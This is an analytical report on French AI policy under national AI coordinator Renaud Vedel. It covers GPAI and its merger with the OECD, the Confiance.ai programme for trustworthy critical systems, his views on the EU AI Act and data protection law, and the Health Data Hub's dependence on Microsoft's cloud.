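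In June 2023, the government announced a €58 million call for shared generative AI resources and a €40 million expansion of the Jean Zay supercomputer. The expansion more than tripled its power, to 126 petaflop/s, but demand was soon more than five times supply. By late 2024, Avrin counted more than a dozen French companies in generative AI, including Mistral.

The auditors call this change of direction a success and note that the coordinator met many founders before they set up their companies. Public grants can explain only a small part of the growth. The first commitments under the €58 million call came in June 2024, and €9 million had been paid out a year later, whereas French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024.

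## What did Vedel do abroad and say about trustworthy and sovereign AI?

Vedel's best-documented work abroad was helping to run the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) for part of his time as coordinator. GPAI brings governments and experts together to study AI, but it cannot make rules. France hosted GPAI's annual summit in Paris three days after ministers presented the second phase.

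Other officials handled most of France's digital diplomacy. According to the Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères' *Rapport d'activité 2020*, the ministry's ambassador for digital affairs led the French delegations in UN talks on the security of cyberspace. The ambassador was also responsible for building a common French position with other ministries. The report has a chapter on an international framework for AI, so Vedel shared even his own subject with the ambassador. Research cooperation with Germany followed a roadmap that ministers had adopted in October 2019, before Vedel's appointment, and Inria had its own agreement with the German research centre DFKI.

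### How GPAI worked

France and Canada started the initiative in 2018 (ActuIA, 2021) and launched it as GPAI in 2020 with 13 other founding members, including the United States, India and the European Union. Members had to accept the AI principles the OECD had adopted in 2019.

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes a Council of ministers or their deputies, which set GPAI's direction and made final decisions, including on new members. Below it, a Steering Committee of five government representatives and six others drew up work plans and created working groups. A community of 100 to 150 experts did the research, taking part as individuals and working about six to eight hours a month without pay.

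GPAI's working groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation operated from Paris, and those on responsible AI and data governance from Montreal. GPAI added a group on the pandemic in 2020. Inria ran the Paris centre that supported the experts, and the OECD hosted the secretariat, also in Paris. France thus had a good deal of practical influence over GPAI, which had little formal power.

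### Vedel as co-chair

A GPAI profile lists Vedel as co-chair of its Steering Committee but gives no dates. The first elected committee took office at the end of 2020. Its five government members were France, Canada, the United States, Italy and Japan, according to ActuIA. Vedel almost certainly co-chaired the committee at some point between then and his departure in July 2022.

Vedel most likely took up the committee post at the Paris summit in November 2021. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) confirms that Canada's term as Council chair ended there, and France was next in line. If the post came with the Council chair, Vedel held it for about eight months.

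As co-chair, he could influence which projects the experts took on and in what order. But the committee worked to the Council's instructions, and France had only one of the committee's eleven seats. The committee also had only a small part in admitting new members. In 2021 it assessed each applicant and made a recommendation, and the Council decided by a two-thirds majority. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the committee could discuss applicants and give its views to an Executive Council, which made the assessment.

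Vedel also belonged to ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, as his other profile from GPAI and the OECD shows. The two organizations were therefore already drawing on some of the same people.

### What came of the Paris summit

Inria ran the summit on 11 and 12 November 2021. According to Digital Watch's *2nd GPAI Summit*, the working groups were to report on ten topics from that year's programme, and there were extra sessions on regulation, Earth observation and AI in Latin America. The chair of the expert community presented its work to Macron, according to the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*. Vedel appeared in the experts' closing plenary on the second afternoon, alongside a Canadian official and three experts.

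GPAI's work produced studies and recommendations. Its *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021), for example, covers a strategy for using AI responsibly for the environment, including support for climate projects. It carries a notice that it reflects the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily those of GPAI or its members. The Canadian minister, François-Philippe Champagne, encouraged governments to act on the experts' proposals, and the Government of Canada called the 2021 projects "preliminary". One task of the French presidency was to turn them into something governments could use, and Vedel left about two-thirds of the way through the presidency.

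### GPAI's merger with the OECD

The agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a new one but failed, as GPAI (2024) explains in the document proposing the merger. They extended the old agreement by six months and asked a group of 18 members to find a lasting solution. The group proposed either a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint partnership with it under the GPAI name. Members chose the partnership, which began in July 2024.

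The Court of Accounts describes the collaboration as a French initiative of 2023 and does not mention the failed negotiations. France may well have proposed closer ties during the talks. But the merger also rescued an organisation that was about to lose its secretariat, so it is weak evidence that the original design succeeded.

The partnership now has 46 member countries and the European Union, with more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Much of this growth came from the merger, which brought in every OECD member that had not already joined. The two newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, had joined by the Council's meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. The current projects GPAI (2026) listed there include research on AI agents and a system for organisations to report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct.

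A Steering Group has replaced the committee that Vedel co-chaired. It prepares proposals for a plenary of all members but cannot take decisions itself. The Paris centre has kept a seat on the group. The auditors call the partnership one of the main bodies in the international governance of AI. That description is generous, because the partnership still works through analysis and voluntary tools.

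### Confiance.ai and the testing of critical systems

GPAI promoted trustworthy AI as a principle. France's main attempt to put it into engineering practice was Confiance.ai, the software programme that came out of the first phase's grand challenge on secure and certifiable AI. In its 2021 press kit, the Ministère de l'Économie set out the government's requirements for an AI system, which had to produce correct and reliable results, withstand deliberate attacks, behave in ways people could interpret, be fair, and protect sensitive data.

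These requirements are hardest to meet in critical systems, where a failure can injure people or interrupt an essential service. A company that wants to put AI in a train or an aircraft must prove to a certification body that the system works, including in conditions that were rare in its training data. Ordinary software testing is poorly suited to this because nobody has written out the rules that a trained model follows.

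Confiance.ai had a budget of €45 million over four years, including €15 million from private partners. Nine companies helped start it: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. They worked with the research organisations CEA and Inria and two technological research institutes, SystemX at Saclay and Saint-Exupéry in Toulouse. The ministry expected about forty partners by the end of 2021, including the national testing laboratory (LNE). Many of these companies had a direct interest in the tools because they would one day have to certify AI in their own products.

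The programme was to deliver a first version of its platform at the end of 2021, with tools for designing, qualifying and deploying AI systems. It eventually published more than a hundred software components, a solid output given the departures among the grand challenges' coordinators. The real measure of success would be how many companies used these components to get a product certified, and the number of components does not show that.

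In the second phase, the government planned to move the tools out of the laboratory and test them in real conditions. It also planned to open shared testing platforms to all kinds of companies and set up a partnership with German industry. It had a legal deadline in mind too, because the European Commission had proposed a regulation on AI in April 2021.

### Preparing for the European AI Act

The proposed AI Act would allow most uses of AI but place strict requirements on "high-risk" ones. The ministry expected it to have at least as strong an effect as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies would need technical means of meeting the requirements, and the ministry wanted French suppliers to develop them quickly. It saw the requirements as creating a market as well as a burden, citing an estimate by the consultancy EY that, in nine major industries, €52 billion of the €80 billion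 invested privately in AI projects in 2021 went to applications that needed trustworthy AI.

France has continued this work since. The Court of Accounts reports that France coordinates TestAI, the only project preparing the EU's future support structures for testing whether systems comply with the AI Act. In January 2025, the government announced an institute for AI evaluation and security, Inesia, which links existing bodies such as the LNE and Inria without creating a new legal entity. The state planned to spend €36 million on evaluation and security, but had committed none of it by the end of June 2025.

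The coordinator could only advise on the draft. Ministers and diplomats negotiated it, and France chaired the talks among the member states in the first half of 2022.

### What Vedel said about regulation

Vedel joined the European debate before the Commission had drafted the AI Act. On 15 July 2020 he was a speaker at a discussion of whether the Commission's white paper on AI, a consultation document published that February, had the right tools to make the EU more competitive. The host was the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. The foundation's page lists Vedel but doesn't quote him, so it doesn't show which side he took.

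Two later statements are in Vedel's own words, both made after he left office. The first comes from a hearing before the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly of employers, unions and associations. In the extract published on 19 September 2024 as CESE's *Il faut prendre en compte les caractéristiques des nouvelles technologies* (2024), he argued that limiting the risks of AI in products and services requires considering its particular characteristics. This is close to the reasoning behind the AI Act, but too general to show what he thought of the Act's contents.

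The second, which is much more detailed, is an article Vedel wrote for *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a special issue of the Horizons party's magazine. The party's founder, Édouard Philippe, was Prime Minister when Vedel became coordinator. Vedel probably wrote the article around May 2025, since he gives ChatGPT's age as 30 months.

Vedel supported much of the AI Act. He approved of labelling AI-generated content and telling people when they are dealing with a machine. He also favoured regulating uses that could be unsafe or discriminatory, and supervising the systems involved from data collection through to use.

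His objections were to the Act's timing and method. He argued that Europe, unlike any of its partners, had gone straight to binding law without first experimenting with softer rules. He thought negotiators had rushed the final stage and concentrated on large models while missing recent progress in interactive AI and AI agents. He concluded that the Act would need simplifying.

His best example was the Act's limit on how long a company can test a high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market. Vedel wrote that the limit had fallen from two years in an early version to six months. Many biological, climatic and business patterns follow the calendar year, so a six-month test can give misleading results. A test of a system that predicts hospital admissions, for instance, might not include winter. Vedel wanted at least two full annual cycles of data.

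The argument is sound, although he left out that a company can extend such a test once, by another six months. A test can therefore last up to a year, which is long enough to cover every season but not to compare one year with the next.

Vedel also criticised data protection law. He thought its basic ideas dated from the 1970s and suited a time when an organisation processed data for one defined purpose. In his view, the law was a poor fit for the several stages of an AI model, including training, specialisation and the reduction of bias. He complained that European regulators had issued their first opinion on the subject only in December 2024. He warned that unless regulators moved faster, Europe would not develop its own AI for health or education, since both need personal data.

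The Court of Accounts views the same rules more favourably. According to the auditors, the December 2024 opinion established that developers do not always need people's consent to train a model on their data, because a "legitimate interest" can be enough. In 2025 a large American company decided to train its models on Europeans' personal data in compliance with the GDPR, which the auditors take as confirmation that the law allows such systems. They also praise the practical guidance of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, but accept that AI companies remain wary, particularly of the new Act. Vedel was right that the opinion came late, but the law has proved more flexible than his article suggests.

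### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

In 2020 the Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères said France's aim was for Europe to make its own digital choices "without protectionism". The 2021 plan applied the same idea to software by setting aside €32 million for platforms that France or Europe could control. Its main example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that Inria had supported from the beginning and that millions of data scientists used.

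In the Horizons article, Vedel similarly argued that Europe should become a world leader in certain specialities, so that its partners would also depend on it. His example was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, which partly offsets Europe's weakness in designing and producing AI chips. He rejected the idea that Europe should make everything itself, if only because it could not afford to.

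He made an exception for cloud computing. He considered Europe's "almost absolute" dependence on American providers a serious vulnerability because so much of society runs on their infrastructure. He still favoured working with them on more secure services, but wanted Europe to build a fully sovereign industry alongside them over the next decade.

Vedel also blamed education and finance for Europe's weakness. French schools still did not treat computing as a core subject, whereas Britain had done so since 2014. He repeated his concern from June 2020 that the country trained too few technicians below engineer level. Start-ups that needed more than €100 million could find almost no European investor able to support them.

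These are reasonable priorities, but they leave open what a government should do when its most useful data is already on an American cloud, a problem France faced throughout Vedel's time in office.

### The Health Data Hub

The government set up the Health Data Hub in 2019 to give researchers easier access to the country's medical data, and the platform used Microsoft's cloud. The servers were in Europe, but American law can require a US company to hand over data it controls. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main agreement for transferring personal data to the United States because of the powers of American intelligence agencies. A group of associations, unions and individuals then asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the platform.

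The Conseil d'État refused an immediate suspension in an urgent order of 13 October 2020. It accepted that it could not rule out a request from the American authorities, but it found no illegality serious and obvious enough to justify suspension, and it recognised the public interest in using the data against Covid-19. It told the platform to obtain stronger safeguards from Microsoft under the CNIL's supervision. The following month the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised the CNIL that the platform would move to another solution within two years.

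The platform missed its November 2022 deadline for leaving Microsoft's cloud and was still there three years later. The deadline passed four months after Vedel's departure, while the coordinator's post was vacant.

The coordinator's office helped review French alternatives, but the health minister made the promise, and the coordinator had no power to make the platform change supplier.

The Court of Accounts complains that the argument over hosting overshadowed the benefits of using the data. Hosting was also only one obstacle. The Court notes that French law still requires prior authorisation for some health research, although the GDPR was supposed to replace such procedures by making organisations more responsible for how they use data.

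Vedel later wanted health data to circulate and Europe to depend less on American clouds, but in this case the two aims conflict. Waiting for a suitable European host delays the research, and going ahead with Microsoft deepens the dependence. The government would have eased the conflict if it had kept its two-year promise. In November 2025 the auditors still listed data, including its sovereign storage, among five critical challenges that French AI policy had not sufficiently addressed.
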